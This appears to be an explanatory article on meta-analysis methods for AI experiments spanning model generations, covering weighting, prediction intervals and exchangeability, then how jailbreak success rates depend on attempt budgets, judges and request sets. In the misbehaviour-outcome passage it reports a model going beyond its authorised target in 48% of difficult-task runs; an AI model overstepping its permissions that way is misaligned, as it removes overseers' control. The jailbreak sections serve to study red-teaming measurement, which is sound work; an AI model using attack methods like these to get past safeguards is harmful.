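# Pooling AI experiment results across changing model generations

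## What is a meta-analysis, and what changes when the subject is an AI model?

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of two or more separate studies. It usually produces a weighted average of those results, with an interval that expresses the uncertainty. Medical researchers rely on the method because many trials are too small to settle a question alone. Researchers who experiment on AI models now also produce many results, such as how often a model gives help it is supposed to refuse when someone tries to trick it, how much better people perform with a model's assistance, and how often a model goes outside its instructions. Developers replace these models every few months, so twenty such results may well concern a dozen different systems, some of which nobody can run any more.

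Averaging study results makes sense only if the studies concern the same thing, or things similar enough to count as members of one stable population. The arithmetic of meta-analysis is not difficult, and much of it expresses that assumption mathematically.

### Effect sizes and weights

A study's effect size is its result on a scale that allows comparison with other studies. For example, two tests of an AI tutor may use different exams, one marked out of 20 and the other out of 100. For each test, an analyst can take the difference in average marks between students with and without the tutor, and divide it by the standard deviation of the marks. This gives a standardised mean difference. A value of 0.5 means that the average student with the tutor scored half a standard deviation higher than the average student without it. Analysts use other scales for other kinds of data, such as the percentage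 change for task times or the log odds ratio for rates.

Every effect size also contains sampling error, because chance affects which students take part or which prompts researchers try. The standard error measures the typical size of this error, and quadrupling the number of students halves it. More precise studies should count for more, so the usual rule is inverse-variance weighting, in which a study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the handbook published by the medical-review network Cochrane, describes this rule.

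$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2}, \qquad M = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad SE(M) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the effect size of study $i$, $s_i$ is its standard error, and $M$ is the pooled estimate. If all the studies measure the same quantity, these weights give the most precise average.

### One true effect, or many

That "if" is the common-effect model, also known as the fixed-effect model. There is one true value $\theta$, and the studies differ only through sampling error:

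$$y_i = \theta + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, s_i^2)$$

Suppose one team measures a gain of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05, and another measures 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10. The weights are 400 and 100, and the average is (400 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.50) / 500 = 0.26.

A gap of 0.30 is large beside those standard errors, though, and the statistic $Q$ puts a number on the discrepancy:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - M)^2, \qquad I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}$$

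If $k$ studies shared a single true effect, $Q$ would average $k-1$, which is 1 here, but the observed $Q$ is 7.2. $I^2$ is the excess of $Q$ over $k-1$, divided by $Q$ (analysts set negative values to zero). Here it is 6.2 / 7.2, or 86%, so sampling error accounts for only about a seventh of the observed variation.

$I^2$ is a proportion that depends on how large the studies were as well as how far apart their effects are, so it is easy to misread as a measure of the gap alone. If both teams had obtained the same two results with half the standard error, $I^2$ would have been 97%, but the gap would still have been 0.30.

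The random-effects model drops the single true value. Each study has a true effect of its own, and these true effects scatter around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, the between-study variance:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2), \quad e_i \sim N(0, s_i^2)$$

The simplest estimate of $\tau^2$, which DerSimonian and Laird introduced in 1986, comes straight from $Q$:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i} = \frac{6.2}{160} \approx 0.039$$

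With two studies there is a more intuitive way to the same figure. The squared gap between the results is 0.09. Sampling error alone would produce a squared gap of 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125 on average. What remains is 0.0775, and half of it belongs to each study. (Deeks and colleagues note that other estimators have done better in simulations. The one they make the default in their software, restricted maximum likelihood, also gives 0.039 here.)

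The new weights are $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and they change the answer from 0.26 to about 0.34.

| | Effect size | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 400 (80%) | 24.2 (54%) |
| Team B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100 (20%) | 20.5 (46%) |
| Average | | | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Team B's share of the weight more than doubled without any new data. Under the common-effect model, both teams measure the same number, so Team A's more precise result gets most of the weight. Under the random-effects model, each team has observed one member of a varied population. Even a perfect measurement of one member reveals little about the population's mean, so past a certain point extra precision adds almost nothing. The variance of 0.039 that both studies share is much larger than the difference between their own variances, 0.0025 and 0.01.

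This becomes a problem if small studies tend to exaggerate effects, perhaps because researchers publish the striking ones, since the random-effects average then moves towards the exaggerated results. Deeks and colleagues regard that as an unfortunate consequence of the model, but they still warn against using a test for heterogeneity to choose between the two models. The choice should depend on what the analyst believes about the studies.

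### The prediction interval

An average of 0.34 describes the centre of the true effects but not their spread. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates this with two data sets. One contained eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, and their results agreed closely. The other contained 80 invented studies whose results varied widely. The larger number of studies exactly offset the scatter, so both data sets had the same random-effects mean and standard error. A doctor who saw only the mean and its confidence interval could not have told them apart.

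Their remedy was a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study should fall if it comes from the same population as the old ones. In the version that Deeks and colleagues now give, it is

$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE(M)^2}$$

where the multiplier $t_{k-1}$ is the value that a t-distributed variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds only 2.5% of the time. It is close to 2 when there are many studies and much larger when there are few. The 2009 formula had $k-2$ degrees of freedom, a choice for which Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, find no convincing theoretical basis.

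The prediction interval can change how we interpret a result. Higgins and colleagues pooled 14 studies comparing the task-switching ability of people with eating disorders and healthy people. The mean difference was about 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.53, clearly above zero. The prediction interval, however, ran from −0.01 to 0.74, which just includes zero. A Bayesian analysis that fully accounted for the uncertainty in $\tau^2$ widened it to −0.12 to 0.84.

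The formula is useless for Team A and Team B. With two studies, $t_{k-1}$ is 12.71 and the interval runs from about −2.8 to 3.5, which extends beyond any effect a tutor could plausibly have. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies and small studies do not give systematically different results from large ones. Even then, Mátrai and colleagues showed by simulation that the 95% coverage holds only on average, over many repetitions of the whole exercise. When there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all of the true effects but a minority cover far fewer, and nobody can tell from one published interval which kind it is.

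### Why analysts move rates to a log-odds scale

Many experiments on AI models produce a rate, such as 55 successes in 100 attempts. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, advise against averaging raw percentages. Rates near 0% or 100% do not follow a normal distribution, and the usual 95% confidence interval can include impossible values. For 98 successes in 100 attempts, its upper limit is 100.7%.

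The log odds of a rate $p$, and the variance that goes with $e$ successes in $n$ attempts, are

$$y = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{e} + \frac{1}{n-e}$$

The log odds scale has no upper or lower limit, and a change of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 in log odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 because it halves the number of failures. The difference in log odds between two rates is called a log odds ratio. Its size is the same whether an analyst counts successes or failures, and only the sign changes. Ratios of the rates themselves lack this property. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies successes by 1.06 and failures by 0.5.

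The choice of scale can matter more than the choice between a common-effect and a random-effects model. For example, suppose two tests of 100 attempts each have 55 and 95 successes. On the raw scale, the test at 95% has the smaller variance and gets about five times the weight, so the common-effect average is 89%. On the log-odds scale, the test at 55% gets about five times the weight, and the average, converted back to a percentage, is 66%. Random-effects weights bring the two averages closer, to 75% on the raw scale and 82% on the log-odds scale.

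Lin and Xu found that most of the recent meta-analyses of single rates use a "double-arcsine" transformation rather than log odds. Its variance depends only on the number of attempts, but the transformed number has no plain meaning and is troublesome to convert back to a percentage. They recommend keeping the log-odds scale and fitting the counts directly with a binomial model, which also works when some tests produced no successes. With fewer than about ten studies or events, the fitting may fail. Lin and Xu warn that the older methods will still return an answer in such cases, but it may be badly biased.

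### Regression on the characteristics of studies

Higgins and colleagues distinguish three positions that an analyst can take when true effects differ. The effects may be unrelated, in which case there is nothing to pool. They may be different but similar, which is the random-effects model. Or some known characteristic of the studies may explain part of the difference, and then a meta-regression is in order:

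$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i$$

The moderator $x_i$ might be the release date, in years, of the model that study $i$ tested. Then $\beta_1$ is the change in effect size per year of release, and $\tau^2$, the variance of $u_i$, shrinks to the variation that release date doesn't explain. If $y_i$ is a log odds and $\beta_1$ is −0.5, the odds of success fall by about 40% with each later year of release.

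Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, and the example of Team A and Team B shows why. If B's tutor ran on a model released a year after A's, a line with a slope of 0.30 a year fits the two results exactly. But B's students may also have been younger and had more lessons, and a line based on either of those differences would fit just as well.

### A drug keeps its composition

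An ibuprofen tablet today contains the same molecule as one from a trial twenty years ago. Patients, doses and hospitals vary between trials, and $\tau^2$ normally accounts for that variation. With AI models, the thing being tested also changes, and in more than one way.

The largest change is a new model generation, a major release in a model family for which the developer trains a model from scratch or substantially retrains one. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, belongs to a newer generation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

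Smaller changes can happen under an unchanged name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has offered names ending in "-latest" that moved automatically to each new snapshot, a fixed, dated version of a model. Two teams using the same name in different months could therefore test different systems. From its 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic ties each model name to one fixed set of weights and configuration. This helps researchers identify which model was tested, but they may not be able to test it again, because Anthropic regularly retires older models and customers can then no longer use them.

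Results also depend on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring used to test the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for AI systems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the lower-scoring harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI had reported a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

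When two models are tested in different harnesses, comparing their scores directly makes the harness difference look like a difference between generations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In Sol's harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, but 37 points of the published gap came from the harness rather than the new model.

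Higgins and colleagues split the effect that a study evaluates into the true effect and a bias from the way the researchers ran the study, and they acknowledge that the two are often impossible to separate in practice. For example, a low rate of successful attacks may mean that the model is robust or that the attacker was weak. Variation in either across studies adds to $\tau^2$, the between-study variance.

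Medicine's best precedent for pooling across AI models is pooling trials of different drugs from one class. Deeks and colleagues accept such an average if the question is about the class. A random-effects analysis also requires exchangeability, which Higgins and colleagues explain as a judgement that the effects are probably similar but that nobody could say beforehand which will be larger. Someone who knows the release dates of two models can often predict which effect will be larger, or at least make a reasonable guess. Higgins and colleagues would then allow exchangeability only for what remains after a regression on the relevant characteristic. Analysts need to decide what an average over generations would describe before fitting a statistical model, and the age of published evidence makes this pressing.

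### Three outcomes

The difficulty takes a different form for each of the three things that researchers most want to pool.

Attack success is the share of attempts that get a model to produce forbidden output. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides which attempts succeeded. If a tester sends 200 trick prompts and the judge counts 30 successes, the rate is 15%, the log odds are −1.73 and the standard error is 0.20. The standard error covers only chance variation in those 200 attempts. A stricter judge or a more inventive tester would have produced a different rate from the same snapshot.

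Uplift is how much access to a model changes what people achieve. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) pooled 37 studies of generative AI in mathematics lessons, with 6,061 participants, and estimated an average learning gain of 0.52 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). The model is only part of the treatment in these studies. Strohmaier and colleagues cite O'Neill's objection that "AI" is not a coherent intervention, since its effect depends on the learning activity around it, and they examine features such as hours of use and whether the software supplemented or replaced a teacher.

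Misbehaviour covers actions that a model takes against its instructions or outside its permissions. OpenAI tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own models. The 0% is also difficult to pool, because a rate of exactly zero has no log odds. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts, but the rate used in the average then depends on the number of runs. No violations in 50 runs is entered as a rate of about 1%, and no violations in 500 runs as about 0.1%.

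## What does an average across model generations describe?

Suppose five teams have each tested a different generation of the same AI tutor, and someone pools their results. An auditor who wants to know how much the tutor has helped pupils so far needs the average effect over the tested models. A school that has just licensed the current version needs the effect of that one model. An education ministry planning for next year needs the effect of a model the developer hasn't released yet.

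The three readers need different numbers unless all five models had the same effect. Higgins and colleagues list the mean, the effect in a particular study and the effect in a new study as separate aims of a meta-analysis, and they consider prediction for a new study potentially the most relevant. They also complain that people often mistake the mean for "the overall effect".

### Five generations on a straight line

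In order of release, the five studies find effects of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 standard deviations, each with a standard error of 0.05. Every study has a weight of 400, so the average is 0.30, and the other quantities follow from the formulas for $Q$, $I^2$ and $\tau^2$:

$$Q = 400\,(0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 40, \qquad I^2 = \frac{40-4}{40} = 90\%, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{36}{1600} = 0.0225$$

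The random-effects standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(0.0025+0.0225)/5} = 0.071$, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.44. For the prediction interval, the 2009 formula with $k-2 = 3$ degrees of freedom has a multiplier of 3.18:

$$0.30 \pm 3.18\sqrt{0.0225 + 0.0050} = 0.30 \pm 0.53$$

The interval therefore runs from −0.23 to 0.83. (With $k-1$ degrees of freedom it would run from −0.16 to 0.76.)

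For the auditor, 0.30 is a correct answer. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, show that an inverse-variance average can be used even when the studies have different true effects, although many textbooks allow it only when all the studies share one. The average estimates a weighted mean of the different true effects, for the population formed by merging the study populations. They call this the fixed-effects model, in the plural, to distinguish it from the common-effect model, which assumes a single true effect.

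The fixed-effects standard error is $1/\sqrt{2000} = 0.022$, less than a third of the random-effects figure. The random-effects figure is larger because it includes uncertainty from which models ended up in the sample. That uncertainty matters for conclusions about models in general, but an auditor who cares only about these five models can ignore it.

However, the sizes of the studies then determine what the average describes. If the team with the oldest model had recruited four times as many pupils, its standard error would have been 0.025 and its weight 1,600. The fixed-effects average would have dropped to 0.225, although no tutor had become worse. Stevens argues in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects and fixed effects approaches* that the variances of whatever studies a reviewer finds define the target after the fact. Rice and colleagues concede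 part of this. They consider the average useful when the merged population resembles one that somebody cares about, and less so when a few huge studies distort the mix. That resemblance is hard to achieve for AI models, since researchers may keep testing an old model long after most users have moved to a newer one.

For the school, 0.30 is right only if it happens to use the third generation. The current model's own study gives 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.60. A random-effects analysis can also produce an estimate for a single study, by moving the study's result towards the average by a fraction

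$$\lambda_i = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.0025 / 0.025, or a tenth, and the estimate for the newest model becomes 0.48. This model's result is extreme because the model is the newest, but the correction moves it towards its predecessors' results as if it were probably due in part to luck. A correction of a tenth does little harm. If the newest study had been small, with a standard error of 0.15, and the average and $\tau^2$ were the same, the correction would have moved the estimate halfway to the average, from 0.50 to 0.40.

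If the trend continues, the ministry's tutor will have an effect of 0.60. The prediction interval covers that value and those of the seventh and eighth generations, 0.70 and 0.80, but not the ninth's, 0.90. Covering the next generation is not very impressive for an interval more than one standard deviation wide. The effects in its lower half, from −0.23 to 0.30, are no better than that of a model two generations out of date.

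### Exchangeability

The formula for the prediction interval uses effect sizes and standard errors but no dates. If the same five results had come in the order 0.40, 0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.30, the average, $I^2$, $\tau^2$ and the interval would not change, but hardly anyone would forecast 0.60 from that series.

Ignoring the order is legitimate if the effects are exchangeable, so that nobody can tell beforehand which will be larger. Formally, the joint distribution of the true effects is the same however we permute their labels:

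$$p(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) = p(\theta_{\pi(1)}, \dots, \theta_{\pi(k)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

The prediction interval extends this judgement to a study that nobody has run. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* derives the interval by assuming that the new effect is drawn from $N(\mu, \tau^2)$, the same normal distribution as the old effects, independently of the estimated mean. The difference between the new effect and the estimated mean then has variance $\tau^2 + SE(M)^2$, which is the expression under the square root.

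If the five tutor effects are exchangeable, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, so a perfect climb from oldest to newest has a probability of 1 in 120. A sixth effect has a one in six chance of being the largest so far. The distribution behind the prediction interval is also symmetrical around 0.30, so it assigns the same probability, about 8%, to a sixth effect below zero as to one above 0.60. We can tell from the results in order of release that these two outcomes are not equally likely.

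*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting probabilities of this kind alongside the interval, as the expected share of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. This is helpful when the studies are comparable. For the tutors, analysts would tell the ministry that there is an 8% risk of harm, but that figure comes entirely from treating the generations as interchangeable.

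A trend also changes what $\tau^2$ means. In a stable population, more studies bring the estimate closer to a fixed value. With the tutors, the estimate reflects how many generations the analyst has included. It rises from 0.0225 after five generations to 0.0725 after nine, and it will keep rising as long as the trend continues.

A prediction interval that covers every new generation is not evidence that the generations are exchangeable. If effects keep rising along a straight line and someone recomputes the interval after every release, it will still cover the next generation every time, because it widens as the series grows. In a long series of evenly spaced effects, the standard deviation is about 0.29 of the distance between the oldest and the newest, so two standard deviations reach 0.58 of that distance above the average. The newest effect is 0.50 of that distance above the average,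 so the interval always extends slightly beyond it.

### A cumulative average rises at half the speed

A cumulative meta-analysis recomputes the pooled estimate each time a study arrives. It looks like a natural way to check for change, since a moving effect ought to produce a moving line. It does, but the line moves too slowly. If the effect of generation $i$ is $a + bi$ and the studies have equal weights, the average after $k$ generations is

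$$M_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a + bi) = a + \frac{b(k+1)}{2}$$

Each new generation raises the effect by $b$ but the average by only $b/2$, so after $k$ generations the average is $b(k-1)/2$ below the newest effect. With $b = 0.10$, the gap is 0.20 after five generations and 0.40 after nine.

| Generation | Result | Cumulative average | 95% confidence interval (random effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
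| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |

The first and fifth separate results differ by 0.40, more than five times the standard error of the difference, so the effect is not steady. Someone who looked only at the cumulative plot could reasonably conclude that it is, and that the estimates vary around it by chance, because a horizontal line at 0.18 passes through all five of its confidence intervals.

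The lag is worse when an older model has attracted most of the research. If ten equally precise studies of one generation all find 0.30 and a single study of its successor finds 0.60, the effect has doubled, but an equally weighted average moves only from 0.30 to 0.33. A flat cumulative plot is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing. Plotting the individual results by model release date is a better check and needs no extra data. If an effect is falling, as developers hope attack success rates will, the cumulative average will be too high for the same reason.

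### Should anyone publish an average of unlike results?

Statisticians disagree about whether to report an average when $I^2$ is 90%. Rice and colleagues quote a textbook by Hartung and co-authors that tells analysts to make sure the effects are homogeneous before any meta-analysis. Some reviewers set a cutoff for pooling. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a systematic review of research on breathlessness, pooled proportions only where the prediction interval was no wider than 10%. The argument against reporting an average is that readers remember the single number and apply it to situations where it is false.

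Higgins and colleagues take the other side, provided the analyst reports the whole distribution of effects, ideally with a prediction interval. IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016), in *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, suggest that revealing the variation between studies may be one of the main merits of a meta-analysis. They prefer the interval to $\tau^2$ or $I^2$ because it is on the same scale as the effect, so a doctor can compare it directly with the smallest benefit that would justify a treatment.

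An example in Dias, Sutton and colleagues (2011), *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 3*, guidance for the body that appraises treatments for the English health service, shows how much the interval matters for a decision. The mean effect is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.2, and the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.68. The probability that the mean is below zero is 0.0002, but the probability that the effect in a new trial is below zero is 0.162, about 800 times as high. Ades, Lu and Higgins (2005), in *The Interpretation of Random-Effects Meta-Analysis in Decision Models*, had already warned that how analysts interpret a random-effects model can markedly change the result of a decision model. The statistics blog notstatschat (2014) similarly argues that patients making a decision need the range of effects for a new population that might include them.

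Dias and colleagues also give a real example, using 16 trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. The random-effects mean was a log odds ratio of −0.89, which would cut the odds of death by more than half. But the largest trial, ISIS-4, with about 58,000 patients, found slightly more deaths with magnesium (7.6%) than with placebo (7.2%). When Dias and colleagues predicted ISIS-4 from the other 15 trials, its result lay far outside the interval for the mean but inside the prediction interval. The prediction interval would have given doctors some warning that the mean could badly mislead them.

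They add that a random-effects model can fit almost any spread of effects, and that the model fitted equally well with and without ISIS-4. This is a drawback for the tutor results, because the model fits five results on a perfect line as well as five scattered ones. A good fit therefore does not show whether the effect is drifting.

Large surveys of published meta-analyses show that averages often fail to generalise. IntHout and colleagues examined 479 medical meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In 20.3%, it included the exact opposite of the average, such as a harm of 0.5 where the average was a benefit of 0.5. The first proportion was about as high among meta-analyses with more than six studies as among smaller ones, so a shortage of studies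 doesn't explain it. Heterogeneity made a great difference, with only 5 of 206 prediction intervals excluding zero where $I^2$ was above 60%.

Results in ecology and evolutionary biology are similar. In *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions for decoding biological generality in meta-analyses* (2025), Yang, Noble and colleagues re-analysed 512 meta-analyses containing 109,495 effect sizes. The average differed significantly from zero in 321 of them, but the 95% prediction interval excluded zero in only 21 of those 321. Yang and colleagues think this figure is too pessimistic, because a typical ecological study reports several effects, and differences between effects within one study widen the interval. When they removed this within-study variation, the number rose to 71, or 22%. In the other 250, the interval still included zero, so the next study's effect could have the opposite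 sign to the average.

These figures have weaknesses. According to the public peer review of *Interpreting prediction intervals and distributions*, the re-analysis left out moderators that the original meta-analysts may have used, so some intervals may be too wide or too narrow. Another criticism in the review is that the method understates the uncertainty in the variances, which usually makes intervals too narrow. If anything, this suggests that averages generalise even less often than Yang and colleagues found. The review also includes the objection that many researchers legitimately want to know the mean rather than the outcome of one future study. The comparison with AI is also lenient, because ecologists study many species in many places, but new versions do not replace those species every few months, as happens with AI models.

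In *A re-appraisal of fixed effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley advise asking which question an analysis answers rather than whether its model is true. Following this advice removes much of the dispute. For the auditor's question, the tutor example supports pooling. An average of 0.30, printed next to the five results, accurately describes the five models, even with an $I^2$ of 90%.

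For the school's question, the example supports those who refuse to pool the results. The school has a direct measurement of the model it uses, and including results from four older models with smaller effects can only move the estimate away from that measurement.

The ministry's question is more difficult. Reporting the prediction interval is better than reporting the average alone, since the confidence interval ends at 0.44 and excludes the 0.60 that the trend implies. But IntHout and colleagues say that the defence of pooling with a prediction interval applies only when future settings are exchangeable with the old ones. Higgins and colleagues also say that analysts should use random-effects pooling with great caution or not at all in some circumstances, such as when an obvious covariate belongs in a meta-regression. Release date is such a covariate here, so on this point the advocates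 of prediction intervals agree with the people who would not pool.

Dias and colleagues similarly note that the target population for a treatment decision may resemble some trials more than others. The sixth tutor will probably resemble the fifth more than the first. The ministry therefore needs a forecast that starts from the newest model, using either a line fitted through the results or a statistical model that lets the effect drift. Five results are too few to tell whether the next effect will be 0.60 or progress will stall at 0.50, but both are better guesses than 0.30.

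## Can jailbreak success rates be pooled?

Unlike the five tutor studies, jailbreak studies often measure different things. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is a convenient effect size because it is always a percentage and needs no rescaling, but it depends on the attack, target model, set of forbidden requests, judge and number of attempts.

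### The number of attempts

Most studies count requests rather than attempts. Researchers take a list of forbidden requests, try each one up to $K$ times, and record a success if at least one attempt works. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$, the expected rate is

$$P_K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ = 5%, the rate is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

Suppose three teams test the same model with the same attack, the same 200 requests and a perfect judge, but allow 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, they should find about 10, 80 and 199 successes. Pooling these results on the log-odds scale gives an $I^2$ of 98%, and all of this apparent heterogeneity comes from the number of attempts allowed. The random-effects average, converted back to a percentage, is 60%, which is the rate for about 18 attempts,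 a number that none of the teams used.

An analyst who knows $K$ can solve the formula for $p$ and pool the results per attempt, but only if all requests are equally difficult. Suppose one model complies 5% of the time on every request, and another always complies with 5% of the requests and never with the others. Both average 5% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the jailbreak success rate is 99% for the first model and still 5% for the second. A published rate for 100 attempts isn't enough to tell which kind of model produced it, so the conversion requires the results of individual attempts.

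A real model's measured success rate can rise a lot just from sampling more answers to each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 forbidden requests to a small Llama 2 model without any attack. The success rate was 0% under all three of their judges with one answer per request, but 50%, 80% and 100%, depending on the judge, with 100 answers per request.

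The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 attacks the same budget of calls to the target model and recorded the success rate after each call. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, an attack driven by another language model led a repeated-sampling attack by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, repeated sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Two papers, one testing at five calls and the other at 100, would correctly report opposite rankings. A shared budget of calls to the target doesn't equalise everything, since some attacks also rely heavily on a second model, whose calls He and colleagues count separately.

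### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that a success rate estimates a probability, and that researchers often fail to say which one. To define it, they need to specify what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, what conditions the attacker works under, and how to combine several attempts into one result.

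Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: comparing the underlying probabilities would support the intended claim. The second is measurement validity: each rate accurately measures its underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger trial would estimate both numbers more precisely, but the comparison would still be useless.

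They found the same mismatch in a published jailbreak study, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of the attack, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. The attack varied the model's generation settings, so they drew 49 responses to every request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all of them. The rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests but rose slightly above zero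 for others, and a small chance on each attempt can become a large one over many attempts. This is a milder version of the example with two imaginary models above, and it shows that the average rate per attempt is not enough to predict the rate for many attempts.

Their third demonstration concerns the baseline of plain requests. A large comparison of 17 attacks gave each attack about 50 attempts but the plain requests only one. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts at a high temperature, the rate rose to 83%. They used a different judge from the original comparison, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But many of the other attacks had scored below 60% on this model, so their advantage over the plain requests may have come entirely from the extra attempts.

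Two studies that define the same probability may still measure it badly, partly because of the requests they choose. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the "political activities" category of that same comparison and found only one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if fulfilled. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, because a well-behaved model should answer some of them.

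The other reason is the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

$$E(\text{rate}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different errors. For one model, it correctly counts 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the other, it counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures, which gives 60%. With 1,000 requests per model, this spurious difference would be a log odds ratio of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.09, more than six standard errors from zero, and inverse-variance weighting would give it a lot of weight.

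If researchers know a judge's error rates for each model, they can solve the formula for $\alpha$, but these rates are harder to estimate for more robust models because there are fewer real successes to check. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge missed 21 of 85 real successes (24.7%) and wrongly counted 4 of 87 failures as successes (4.6%). A measured rate of 30% would therefore correspond to a true rate of about 36%. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the samples that people checked contained no real successes, so nobody could estimate how many the judge misses.

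### Judges disagree, and by different amounts for different attacks

Experiments that score the same attacks with several judges suggest that a meta-regression can't remove the differences between judges simply by including the judge as a moderator. That would work if one type of judge always reported, say, twice the odds of another.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translation attacks had a 96.0% success rate under a keyword judge, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% under a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% under a language model with a detailed scoring guide. Translation attacks ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

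The language model wasn't always the strictest of the three judges. For a storytelling attack, it counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while the classifier counted none. A single correction for the judge would therefore move the measured success rate for one of these attacks in the wrong direction. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests and didn't validate their judges against independent labels, so their results don't show which judge was right, but the disagreement is far too large to be sampling error.

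A second experiment does have human labels. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight existing judging methods on 330 responses to attacks on GPT-4o mini, after removing responses with obvious refusal phrases. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 73 of the 330, or 22%, were real successes. One method counted no successes, while another counted 305, a rate of 92%. The first method was still right on 78% of the responses because most were failures, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a judge produces usable rates. Removing the obvious refusals made the test harder than usual, and judges would agree more often on a full set of responses.

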